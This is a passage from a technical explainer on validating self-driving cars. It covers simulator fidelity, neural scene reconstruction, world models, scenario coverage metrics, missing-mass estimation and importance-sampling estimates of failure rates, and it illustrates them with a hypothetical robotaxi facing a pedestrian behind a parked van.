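The same simulator therefore produced both false passes and false alarms. When the researchers gave the lidar system the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed every run, real and simulated, so the failures came from perception. The vehicle model had larger errors than this result suggests. In left turns, for example, its turning radius was 45% too small. A large error in one part of the simulator may therefore leave the verdict unchanged even when a less obvious error in the sensor data reverses it.

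Neural reconstruction is meant to close the perception gap by building the simulated scene from real recordings. One method, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as many soft, coloured blobs that software can draw from new viewpoints. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) used it to reproduce a 450 m residential street in Munich lined with parked vehicles. On the real street, a full-size test car with a camera-based steering model completed the route in all three runs. The same model failed about a fifth of the way along in all three runs in the ordinary CARLA simulator, but completed all three with the reconstructed images.

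The verdicts matched, but the paths did not match closely. The simulated car was outside the expected driving corridor in 67% of measurements, by about half a metre on average. In a parked-van test, a sideways shift of half a metre changes when a pedestrian comes into view. The reconstruction was also less accurate for parked vehicles than for the road and contained no moving pedestrians.

*DecoupleGS* (2026) compared how UniAD, a research driving system, responded to real images and to images from four neural simulators. Its average path error was 0.76 m with real images and between 0.82 m and 1.15 m with simulated ones. The shortest time to a collision was 3.5 seconds with real images and 2.4 to 3.3 seconds with simulated ones, so all four simulators made the system look more dangerous than it was. Overstating the danger is safer than understating it, although an average can hide individual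 cases where the system passes in simulation but would fail in reality.

These comparisons used the recorded viewpoints. *FlowSim* (2026) points out that when the car leaves the recorded path, a neural reconstruction has to extrapolate to views that no camera captured. An emergency swerve around a child would take the car off that path. Some developers also check one simulator against another. *Instant NuRec* (2026) ranked five versions of a driving policy in the same order as a slower reconstruction method. This is evidence that the fast method can replace the slow one, but both could be wrong about the real car.

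### Measured gaps in world models

Some world models now come close to real data on average. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a driving system planned almost the same path from simulated images as from the originals. The paths' endpoints after four seconds differed by a median of 0.15 m, and the decisions to go or stop matched in 99.0% of frames. The 1% of frames where they differed could matter a great deal if they include those in which a pedestrian first appears.

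*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) tested six versions of a driving policy in a world model and in real vehicles. The rankings matched for both hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The correlations are probably negative because a high score is good on one scale and bad on the other. With only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for the stronger correlation runs from about −0.99 to −0.24.

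Robot studies report similar correlations, including 0.88 in *PlayWorld* (2026) and 0.98 in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). As with the Veo comparison, these mostly show that a simulator can pick the better policy. Simulated success rates can still be far from real ones. In *Inertial Video World Models* (2026), a robot's success rates at four stages of training were 14%, 56%, 58% and 69% in the world model, and 0%, 63%, 80% and 87% in separate real trials. The world model ranked the stages correctly but overestimated the first, where the robot failed every real trial.

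World models can create false successes by inventing an outcome. In *ProWorld* (2026), training on simulated failures reduced this problem. The program that judges the videos can also report false successes. *RoboWorld* (2026) gives examples of a language model awarding high scores for completing a task even though almost nothing in the scene had changed.

*WorldFailBench* (2026), which tests whether world models can predict the conditions in which a robot policy starts to fail, reports the most worrying result for a safety case. In one example, moving a basket caused the policy's success rate to collapse, but the world model continued to predict a high rate. A world model can therefore be accurate on ordinary tasks but wrong about where failures begin, which is what testers are trying to find.

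### Why edge cases are hardest to validate

Developers most need the simulator for events they have little real data about, which leaves them little data to validate it against. The taxi company may have thousands of recordings in which a pedestrian steps out and the car stops easily, but it has few at dusk, and it hopes never to have one in which the car hits a child.

Track tests can check only some of a simulator's results. In the 2020 experiment with the hesitating dummy, the simulator also found unsafe runs in which the pedestrian started late, but the researchers did not stage them because their equipment was limited. Learned simulators have a further weakness. Ciuffo and colleagues give their lowest rating to models that fit data without representing the physics, because such models are reliable only within the range of those data. A world model trained on video is close to that description,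 even if its images look convincing.

The usual reply is to validate the parts separately and then stage selected cases. Suppose track tests show that glare delays braking by 0.2 seconds and that a wet road reduces deceleration from 7 to 5.5 m/s². A car travelling at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian 12 m ahead stops 1.2 m short in the glare and 1.5 m short on the wet road. A simulator that combines the two effects predicts a collision at just under 5 km/h, even though nobody has staged both conditions together. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend validating the parts as well as the whole because developers will use the simulator beyond the conditions they have tested.

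The prediction is right only if the two effects are independent. A wet road also reflects a low sun, so the delay in both conditions together could be much longer than 0.2 seconds. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that accurate parts do not guarantee an accurate whole, because errors can occur together and each part affects the others over time. The company should therefore use its limited track time to test combinations that might interact and scenarios the vehicle only narrowly passed in simulation. It should also test some simulated passes chosen at random, since engineers may not suspect the conditions that cause a false pass.

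Mixed reality lets engineers safely stage some dangerous combinations of conditions. The company could drive a taxi towards a low sun on a closed wet track and add a simulated child to the camera images. The brakes, road and reflections would be real, and nobody would be at risk. The software would still have to reproduce how glare hides a real child, which engineers could check with a stationary dummy. If the company can neither measure nor stage a condition, a failure in simulation is still worth investigating, but a pass is only weak evidence of how the taxi would behave on the street.

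## Measuring how much of the operating conditions the tests cover

A perfectly accurate simulator would still test only the situations that somebody ran in it. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, scenario types or required behaviours that the tests have exercised, so it is always a fraction:

coverage = items on the list that the tests exercised ÷ all items on the list

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) cites earlier work at the University of York that set two conditions for a useful measure of coverage. Testers must be able to calculate it as a percentage, and they must be able to reach 100% in practice. A count of scenarios run, such as 20,000, meets neither condition because the number of possible scenarios is unlimited. A count of faults found also fails because nobody knows how many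 faults there are.

The same 20,000 parked-van runs can cover anywhere from almost 0% to 100% of the operating conditions, depending on which list of conditions is used. The table assumes that the generator drew the three parameters at random, and that every run took place in daylight and started with the car already at its test speed.

| What the company counts | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
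| Combinations of vehicle speed, distance and walking speed, at ten levels each | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| Combinations of ten parameters, at ten levels each | At most 20,000 of 10 billion | 0.0002% |
| Light conditions: day, night, low sun | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Required behaviours: slowing down beside parked vans, braking for a pedestrian | 1 of 2 | 50% |

A safety case should therefore give the list along with the percentage, and say who drew it up.

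Traffic rules are harder to count than light conditions. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a methodological paper from the French transport ministry, separates clear-cut rules, such as stopping at a stop sign, from vague ones, such as "do not be surprised and do not surprise others". The vague rules apply to far more situations, but a company can't count one as covered after a single run. It first has to break the rule into behaviours a tester can observe, such as slowing down before the car reaches a row of vans.

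Testers can also measure how much of the software itself the tests cover. The SafePlanner tests, for example, covered 38% of the transitions in Apollo's planning code. For neural networks, some testers measure the share of neurons that the tests activate. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues conclude in *Tests and Audit Requirements* that such measures have limited usefulness, because a network's activity may look much the same whether its output is right or wrong.

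### Parameter cells and pairs of values

Dividing each of the three parked-van parameters into ten equal intervals gives 1,000 cells. One of them contains vehicle speeds from 36.7 to 40 km/h, distances from 12 to 15.5 m and walking speeds from 1.25 to 1.5 m/s. Within that cell, the car travelling at 37 km/h stops for a pedestrian who appears 15 m ahead, but at 40 km/h it hits one who appears 12.5 m ahead, and either run would mark the cell as covered.

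Narrower intervals would put the two runs in separate cells, but they would also create many more cells. Régnier and colleagues describe a compromise in which testers first map the failures roughly, then concentrate on border scenarios, which have both passing and failing neighbours. In the example they cite, almost a third of all scenarios were on the border. The company would probably learn more from extra runs there than from another run at 20 km/h with the pedestrian 40 m away.

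With ten parameters, the company cannot test every cell even once. Combinatorial testing sets a smaller target, which is that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. Any two parameters with ten values each have 100 pairs, and a single test can include only one of them, so the company needs at least 100 tests. For all ten parameters, 121 are enough. (A standard design for eleven values per parameter needs 11² tests, and it also works for ten.)

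These tests would include a low sun together with a wet road, but they could easily miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once. Each test contains 120 combinations of three values, so 121 tests include at most 14,520 of the 120,000 possible combinations, or about 12%. Testing every combination of three would take at least 1,000 tests.

Release 14's fault with slow walkers is of this kind, because it appears only when the pedestrian is slow, close enough for the car to hit and far enough away for a faultless car to stop. A fairly wide range of values meets these conditions, so the fault appears in about 16 of every 1,000 random tests, and 121 random tests would have only a 14% chance of missing it. They would be more likely to miss a fault that needs one exact combination of three values.

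### Weighting the conditions by exposure

Counting cells or conditions gives each equal weight, however often it occurs. Suppose 80% of the city's parked-van encounters happen in ordinary daylight, 15% at night and 5% in low sun, and the company has tested day and night. It has covered two of the three conditions, which is 67% by count and 95% by exposure. If an encounter in low sun is ten times as likely to injure someone as one in either of the other conditions, the company has covered only 66% of the risk.

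All three figures are correct. The exposure figure is the right one for a rate claim, while a plain count is better for finding overlooked conditions. Reporting only the 95% would hide the condition most likely to cause an injury.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, add a minimum number of examples for each condition. If P(x) is the probability of condition x and N(x) the number of examples of it, the blind spot is

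B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over every x for which N(x) is less than τ.

With τ = 5, a condition the company has tested four times still counts as blind. The formula can also weight each condition by the harm it could cause.

Pal and colleagues applied it to training data for wristbands that recognise what the wearer is doing. About 95% of expected use fell into conditions with fewer than five examples, but that figure depends on how finely they divided the conditions. In one dataset, they subdivided 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity to get 78 conditions, which enlarged the blind spot even though the data hadn't changed. The 95% comes from an even finer division. They also calculated the probabilities from observed frequencies, which give a condition that never appeared a probability of zero.

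### Estimating what nobody has seen

To estimate how much is missing from a list, the company can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), it came out of their work on breaking the Enigma cipher. Suppose the company draws 10,000 situations at random from recordings of the city's real traffic and sorts them into scenario types. Statisticians call the total probability of all the types absent from the sample the missing mass, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

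missing mass ≈ f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once and n is the size of the sample. If 40 types appear once, about 40/10,000, or 0.4%, of future situations will be of types that the sample doesn't contain.

If we remove one situation from the sample at random, its type will be absent from the other 9,999 only if it was one of the 40 that appeared once. The chance of that is 0.4%. The estimate works because the next situation on the street has almost the same chance of being a type absent from the full sample.

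If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the estimate a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 0.6%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, which for 10,000 situations means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate. The error gets that large only when types seen once make up around two-fifths of the sample, compared with 0.4% here.

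*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* also points out that such results give only the combined probability of everything unseen. By the 3/n rule, any one unseen type probably accounts for less than 0.03% of situations, so the 0.4% probably includes at least a dozen types. These may range in severity from something as harmless as the ice cream van to a child in the road.

The sample also has to represent the traffic the taxis will meet. Ten thousand situations from one street on one afternoon would be poor evidence about the rest of the city, as would a summer sample about winter. The company should also settle its definition of a type before counting. Treating every colour of van as a new type will raise the number of types seen once, and putting all pedestrians into one type may make the missing mass appear to be zero.

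Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, ask how large a sample must be for a catalogue of traffic scenario types to count as complete. A type that makes up one situation in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 samples. They also required every known type to appear, which can take much longer. They used a learned model to sort recorded traffic from German motorways into catalogues of different sizes, then simulated the sampling.

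| Types in the catalogue | Samples needed if the missing type is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Roßberg and colleagues' training set of 9,841 scenarios was large enough to call the 64-type catalogue complete at the one-in-1,000 level, but only a third of the size needed for the 128-type catalogue. A company could therefore make its catalogue count as complete by merging types, though Roßberg and colleagues warn that too few types will group dissimilar situations together. Because they balanced the data so that about two-thirds of the scenarios were lane changes, the scenario frequencies also don't match those of ordinary motorway traffic.

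### When a generator stops producing new types

The company could apply the same formula to its generated scenarios. If 20,000 scenarios from a language model include only two types that appear once, the formula gives 0.01%. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery with AI, explains that this estimate concerns another sample from the current generator, and that it includes invalid samples. Here it means that the generator's next scenario is very unlikely to be a new type, but pedestrians may still do things that the generator will never produce. The formula also requires independent samples, which an optimiser doesn't provide.

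*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) shows that a generator can stop finding new types of collision before it has found them all. Over 1,600 search steps, an existing generator called Legend levelled off at 11 types, while the paper's own search reached 13. A company that used only Legend might have taken the plateau as a sign that there were no more types to find.

A plateau is still a sensible reason to stop running a particular generator. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for tests inside world models, lets testers stop when, over a recent series of runs, coverage has almost stopped growing, hardly any new kinds of valid failure have appeared, and the uncertainty interval for the estimated failure probability is narrow enough. Simulation artefacts must also be rare, and the tests must have no gaps in the required conditions. The testers choose all the thresholds. Meeting them means that more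 runs of the same kind would add little, so the company might do better to try another generator or collect new recordings. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) count stopping rules among the fundamental open questions.

### Scenario databases

Several organisations collect scenarios from recorded traffic so that companies don't have to start from a blank list. De Gelder and colleagues work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that runs one such database, StreetWise. To check whether a database covers an ODD, they attach tags such as "truck" or "changing lane" to each scenario and calculate

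coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, n is the number of examples required, and the sum runs over every pair of tag and category. Suppose the company requires ten examples for each light condition and has 5,000 parked-van scenarios by day, four at night and none in low sun. Its coverage is (10 + 4 + 0)/30, or 47%. The other 4,990 daytime scenarios add nothing.

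They tested the measure on over 200,000 scenarios from German motorways, with 18 tags and ten categories, and found 100% coverage when ten examples were required. They also found that about 75% of moments in the recorded driving belonged to at least one scenario from the ten categories. Adding a single category, "no vehicle ahead", would raise this to 100% without any new data. As they point out, a catalogue with two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also score 100%.

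Coverage scores can be misleadingly high for other reasons. Coverage rises when software detects scenarios that did not occur. The scenarios can also account for every recorded moment but leave out a child the camera missed, so de Gelder and colleagues treat the completeness of the data as a separate question. They add that a vehicle has to cope with the conditions it meets, which may not all be in its ODD.

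A single database is unlikely to contain enough scenarios to cover a system's operational design domain (ODD). *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how the European project SUNRISE built a common interface for searching several databases at once. A follow-up project, SYNERGIES, is still developing measures of how well the selected scenarios cover an ODD, and tools that record each search so that others can reconstruct it. An assessor could use that record to see how a company compiled its tests.

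Pooling databases adds scenario types, but it can distort their frequencies. Children run into the road far more often in a collection of crash reports than in ordinary driving. Op den Camp and de Gelder propose estimating exposure from continuous recordings of vehicles in normal use.

### Labelling recordings automatically with SCOUT

Measuring the coverage of a large set of recordings means labelling every scene, and a person needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) automated the labelling for 90,000 scenes recorded by the self-driving company Nuro. It used 68 types of conflict from a US study of human driving, such as a vehicle turning across another's path.

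A vision-language model learned from 8,000 labelled scenes and then labelled another 80,000. SCOUT, a much smaller model, learned to reproduce those labels from data that the car's perception software had already computed. On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines missed conflicts and false reports, while the larger model scored 0.84. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, and the larger model took 69.4.

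The reference labels came mostly from an automated tool that experts had designed, so the scores show agreement with that tool more than with people. It also looks odd that the larger model matched the reference exactly in 76.2% of scenes but agreed on only 84.5% of individual labels. In the remaining scenes, it would have to differ from the reference on about 44 of the 68 labels on average.

SCOUT's average precision was 0.82, so roughly one in five of the conflicts it reported was not in the reference labels. This matters more for coverage than for most other uses, because one example is enough to count a type as covered. If the model wrongly reported an absent type in one scene in 1,000, it would produce about 90 false examples in 90,000 scenes. People should therefore check the examples of every rare type before the company counts it as covered.

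The taxi company would also need a different list of types, because Yildiz and colleagues took their 68 from groups that describe conflicts between vehicles. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van doesn't clearly fit any of them.

### The French case for and against finite lists

An authority could instead publish a fixed list of scenarios that every vehicle must handle. DGITM sees one clear use for such a list. If a listed situation falls within a vehicle's ODD and the manufacturer hasn't designed for it, the authority has good reason to suspect that the manufacturer hasn't considered everything reasonably foreseeable.

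Its main objection is that people may take passing the list as proof of safety. That would make the regulator responsible for choosing the right scenarios, a duty the law gives to the manufacturer. Experts also find it hard to show that their list is representative. In September 2024, DGITM brought together officials and technical organisations, who came up with scenarios that weren't on the existing lists. This suggests that the earlier lists were incomplete, and the new one may be too.

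Some of the new entries would help the taxi company, such as a pedestrian hidden by a stopped vehicle and a child who runs into the road from behind other vehicles to chase a ball. The ministry also wants scenarios that call for caution even if nobody appears, such as driving past a parking area, and the 20,000 parked-van runs include none of these.

DGITM suggests that regulators list only broad families of scenarios. The manufacturer would explain which families fall outside its ODD and identify the most severe cases in the others. DGITM calls these cases the "severity envelope" and reasons that a vehicle that responds safely to them will also respond safely to milder cases.

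The failures that Li and colleagues found on easier tests count against that reasoning. They occurred in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the affected types of scenario for all four AI-based autopilots, and in 3.9% of lane-change tests for Apollo. The tests involved conflicts between vehicles, so the rates may differ for pedestrians. Li and colleagues also cite work in which autopilots passed a test and then failed it when the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map. A manufacturer that relies on an envelope should therefore also run random tests inside it, which DGITM mentions as a way to choose the final test cases.

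### Wording a coverage claim

An assessor can check a coverage claim if it names the software release, the list and the source of any frequencies. For the parked van, the company could justify the wordings on the left if it had the evidence they describe, but it would need more evidence for those in the middle column.

| Justified by the evidence | Not justified | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran release 14 in all 1,000 combinations of the speed, distance and walking-speed intervals in annex A." | "We tested 100% of parked-van situations." | Light, weather and everything else outside the three parameters |
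| "Our 121 tests of release 14 include every pair of values of the ten parameters in annex B." | "We tested all combinations of conditions." | Most combinations of three or more values |
| "The light conditions in which we tested release 14 account for 95% of the parked-van encounters in our recordings. We have not tested low sun." | "We have covered 95% of the risk." | How dangerous the other 5% is |
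| "Based on 10,000 situations sampled at random from this city's traffic, we estimate that 0.4% of situations are of types absent from the sample." | "Our tests cover 99.6% of what the taxis will meet." | Tests of the types that the sample does contain |
| "The last 5,000 scenarios from this generator included no type that was new to us." | "No unknown scenarios remain." | Situations that the generator cannot produce |
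| "We considered every scenario on the French list and give a reason for each one we excluded." | "Release 14 covers the French list, so it is safe." | Evidence that the car responds safely, and situations that are not on the list |

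## Estimating a failure rate from generated tests

A company can test every condition on its list and still not know how often its car will fail on the road. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware in simulation with pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. Autoware hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs. The researchers left out the trivially easy cases and tested the hardest ones most densely, so this rate depends on their mix of cases and doesn't estimate how often Autoware would hit such pedestrians on a real street.

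To estimate a rate on the road, the company has to replace the generator's proportions with those of the street.

### Importance sampling

The standard correction is importance sampling. Let x be one concrete scenario, P(x) its probability on the street and q(x) its probability under the generator. Let F(x) be 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it passes. The failure rate per real event is then

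r = Σ P(x) F(x), summed over all scenarios.

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

r = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × F(x).

The right-hand side is the average of [P(x)/q(x)] × F(x) over tests that the generator draws. So the company can run n generated tests, give each failure the weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by n. If the generator produces a scenario 500 times as often as it occurs on the street, a failure in that scenario counts as 1/500 of a failure.

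In the parked-van case, an event is a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Suppose the company calls an event late if the pedestrian comes into view less than 2.5 seconds before the car would reach them. Most people look before they step out, so only 0.1% of real events are late. The company makes half of its 10,000 tests late, and within each half it draws speeds and distances in the same proportions as on the street.

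| | Late appearances | All other appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real events | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Failures | 100 of 5,000 | 0 of 5,000 |
| Weighted failures | 0.2 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The corrected rate is 0.2 in 10,000, or 2 in 100,000 events. If a taxi meets one such event per 100 hours, the corrected rate works out to 2 failures in 10 million hours. Finding 100 failures by drawing events at random would have taken about 5 million tests.

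The zero in the last column deserves as much attention as the 100, because a single failure among the ordinary appearances would have added 20 in 100,000 to the estimate, making it eleven times as high. By the 3/n rule, 5,000 passes rule out only failure rates for ordinary appearances above 0.06%, which is 30 times the corrected rate.

The company's target is one avoidable collision per 10 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, a taxi takes 400,000 hours to drive that far and meets 4,000 events. The corrected rate predicts 0.08 collisions over that distance, which meets the target, but the upper bound for ordinary appearances alone allows 2.4, which doesn't. Lowering that bound to 0.08 would require about 150,000 ordinary tests without a failure. These tests take little compute to simulate, though people looking for failures may see them as a waste of time.

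### Where the exposure figure comes from

If late appearances are actually 0.3% of events, each late failure counts three times as much, and the rate rises to 6 in 10 million hours. With only 100 failures found, chance variation is about 20% either way. More simulated tests would reduce that variation but not the error in exposure.

The 0.1% can be estimated only from recordings of real events. Ten thousand recorded events would contain about ten late appearances, and a count of ten is consistent with a true share from 0.05% to 0.18%. At one event per 100 hours, collecting them would take a million hours, or 14 months for 100 cars driving day and night. Cameras fixed beside the street could collect events faster, but they would mostly record people stepping out in front of other drivers. A taxi that slows down beside parked vans gives pedestrians more time, so it meets fewer late appearances.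 A new software release can therefore change both the exposure and the share of tests the car fails.

Every parameter that the generator distorts needs its own correction. For example, drawing walking speeds uniformly makes slow walkers 12 times as common in the tests as in the city. If all 100 failures involve slow walkers, each counts for a twelfth as much as before, and the rate falls to about 1.7 per million events. This calculation assumes that slow walkers are no more likely than others to appear late. If they are more likely to, the company needs to know how often slow walking and late appearance occur together, which it can't estimate from its ten recorded late appearances.

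### Dense reinforcement learning and what followed

The weights are harder to control when a test is a whole drive through traffic. Each of the other vehicles makes a new decision several times a second, and the weight of the drive is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If 400 decisions each had a ratio of 0.95, the weight would be about one in 800 million.

Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a solution in *Nature* in 2023, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Their simulated traffic behaves as it does in recordings, except that at selected moments one vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability learned by a neural network, so most of the likelihood ratios are exactly 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning could not learn when to intervene because nearly all its data came from uneventful driving. The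 researchers discarded the uneventful moments and trained the network on the rest, which is why they call the method dense.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.321% of the generated tests, each 400 m long. The true rate in ordinary simulated traffic was about 20,000 times lower, at 1.58 crashes per 10 million tests, and the weighted estimate agreed with that rate. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 generated tests, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million ordinary tests needed for the same precision.

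Feng and colleagues claimed speed-ups of between a thousand and a hundred thousand times. The largest came from driving a real car running Autoware among virtual traffic on two test tracks, where 156 tests were enough on one track and 117 on the other. They could check the highway estimate against 234 million ordinary simulated tests, but the same check on a track would have required 20 million or more ordinary tests, too many to drive. The number of ordinary tests needed for this precision is roughly 30 divided by the crash rate, so underestimating the crash rate would also exaggerate the speed-up.

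The study covered only road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, so it says nothing about a half-hidden pedestrian or a low sun.

In October 2026 several of the same researchers published a fuller procedure for outside testers. The companion paper to the Autoware results, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), deals with exposure to other drivers' mistakes. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain too few crashes to show how often drivers make serious errors. The researchers therefore made each simulated driver occasionally and briefly overlook one of the six nearest vehicles, and adjusted how often this happened until the simulated crashes resembled real crash statistics.

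Simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. The close match shows that the adjustment worked, but it is not an independent check because crash statistics guided the adjustment.

Liu and colleagues estimated from about 3,500 simulated laps that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They gave the software the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out perception failures. Autoware would also crash about once every 330 miles in ordinary simulated traffic, so a commercial system that crashes less often than people do will be a harder test of the method.

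The Michigan procedure separates its rate estimate from a competency test, which includes the 99 pedestrian runs. Liu and colleagues spread the test's cases across levels of difficulty and explicitly do not estimate a crash rate from them.

### The case that scenario testing lacks a statistical foundation

Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that most scenario-based testing cannot show how much risk remains. One reason is that defects differ greatly in how often they cause failures. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding and fixing fifty of these would leave the software almost as unreliable as before.

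Suppose that the company divides the city's traffic into 100 logical scenarios and runs 100 of its 10,000 tests in each. Two of the scenarios each contain a defect that causes one failure in 1,000 runs. The first scenario makes up 0.01% of real situations and the second makes up 20%, so the second defect causes 2,000 times as many failures on the road. With the tests divided equally, the company has about a 10% chance of finding each defect. If it instead draws all 10,000 tests at random from real traffic, its chance of finding the first defect falls to 0.1%, but its chance of finding the second rises to 86%.

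Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that neither approach is always better. Their model assumes a single defect that engineers repair perfectly once they find it. Even this simple case is enough to show that searching for difficult scenarios does not always improve safety the most.

Their proposed measure of remaining risk is the probability of failure in a situation drawn at random from real operation:

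θ = Σ θᵢ × Opᵢ

Here θᵢ is the failure rate within logical scenario i, and Opᵢ is that scenario's share of real situations. Importance sampling can estimate each θᵢ. They point out that most published work stops at estimating θᵢ for one or a few logical scenarios.

The parked-van rate is likewise only one term in the sum. The company's traffic sample suggested that 0.4% of situations are of types the company has never recorded. If the car failed in one in 100 of those, they would add 4 failures per 100,000 situations. Parked vans would add fewer than that even if every situation in the city involved one.

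The simulator can also bias the estimate. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real estimate into chance variation in each and the simulator's bias. More tests will reduce only the chance variation. In their example, 17 of 500 road situations produce a near miss (3.4%), against 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Doubling the simulated runs doesn't bring the two rates close enough to meet the paper's criterion, but improving the simulator does.

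This comparison works for near misses because they are fairly common. At 2 failures in 100,000, the company would expect 0.01 failures in 500 real events, so the results from a good simulator and a bad one would both match the road data. The company can still use its track comparison to see how sensitive the failure rate is to false passes. If 3.3% of the 4,900 simulated passes in the late-appearance tests were false, the car would fail about 260 of those tests instead of 100.

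### When importance sampling fails

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the generator can produce every situation in which the car might fail. Where q(x) is zero and P(x) is not, there are no results to weight. For example, if the generator never produces scenes with a low sun, the estimated rate leaves out failures in low sun, however carefully the company has measured everything else.

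A very small q(x) is almost as bad, and harder to notice. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a generator can miss a whole region of failures while its measured error looks acceptable. The theorem uses a single normally distributed quantity, which could be the error in a pedestrian's reported position. If the car fails when this error is above +4 standard deviations or below −3, the true failure rate is 138 in 100,000. An engineer who knows only about the failures above +4 centres the generator there. The estimate then settles at about 3 in 100,000, which is over 40 times too low, and repeated runs agree with one another.

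The generator would produce the second kind of failure about once in 780 billion tests. If it did, that one test would have a weight of nearly 500 million and would outweigh all the others.

Less extreme weights can do similar damage. A rough measure of how many failures an estimate really rests on is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w², summed over the failures.

The 100 late failures all have the same weight, so n_eff is 100. Adding one failure from the ordinary half would reduce n_eff to 1.2, because almost the entire estimate would then depend on that one run. A test report should include n_eff and the largest single weight, although neither will show whether the generator missed a region altogether.

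Feng and colleagues found a related problem when they trained the network on tests it had selected itself. The network produced more and more crashes, but the weighted estimate came out too low. A rising number of crashes therefore doesn't show that the estimate is improving. They avoided the underestimate by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

The Michigan generator also predicts which manoeuvres will be dangerous by estimating what would trouble a human driver, so it may miss cases where an automated car fails but a person would have no difficulty. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing in ordinary behaviour, but the generator then finds such failures no faster than random testing.

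Arief and colleagues propose settling for an upper bound on the failure rate. Their method trains a classifier to enclose all the failures, along with some passes, and estimates the probability of that region. The estimate is guaranteed to be an upper bound if making a failed test more extreme always produces another failure. This condition did not hold for most of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested.

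### Searches that give no rate

A company cannot calculate a failure rate from tests generated by an optimiser or a genetic algorithm, because each new test depends on the results of earlier ones and nobody knows the probability q(x) that the search would produce it. The same is true of scenarios written by a language model, scenarios listed in a hazard analysis, and scenarios from traffic models that pick the most dangerous of several plausible paths. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds that searches by optimisation or reinforcement learning usually reach only a limited part of the failure space.

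Results from adaptive stress testing (AST) are easier to misread as failure rates because AST does use probabilities. The title of the truck study by Warner and colleagues mentions importance sampling, but the failure shares the study compares, such as 94.6% for AST, are unweighted. Based on the average log-probabilities they report, a typical AST collision was about 10⁶⁰⁰ times less probable than a typical collision from their diffusion model.

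The diffusion model is meant to produce failures in proportion to their real probability. Even if it did so perfectly, it would show which failures are most common, but not how often failures happen overall. Similarly, a hospital's records can show that most broken bones are wrists, but not how many people in the city break a bone.

Subset simulation is a search method that does allow the failure rate to be estimated. It starts with random events and works towards collisions in stages. At each stage, it generates new events near the most dangerous ones so far, in a way that preserves their relative probabilities. If the car comes within 5 m of the pedestrian in 1% of events, within 2 m in 5% of those, and hits the pedestrian in 4% of those, the failure rate is 1% × 5% × 4%, or 2 in 100,000. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that involved industry practitioners, reports that some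 practitioners already use such techniques and find them hard to apply when a scenario has many parameters. Arief and colleagues warn that these methods, too, can miss a group of failures without any sign that they have done so.

The other searches can still help with a rate estimate. If an optimiser's results show that the car reacts late to slow walkers, the company can make slow walkers a separate group, measure how common they are on the street and draw new random tests from that group.

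### Combining simulation with road miles

Simulation can also support a claim about the failure rate indirectly, as part of the prior confidence that Bayes' rule combines with the road record. The usual calculation needs a prior distribution over all possible failure rates. When a car has had few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which nobody can justify in detail.

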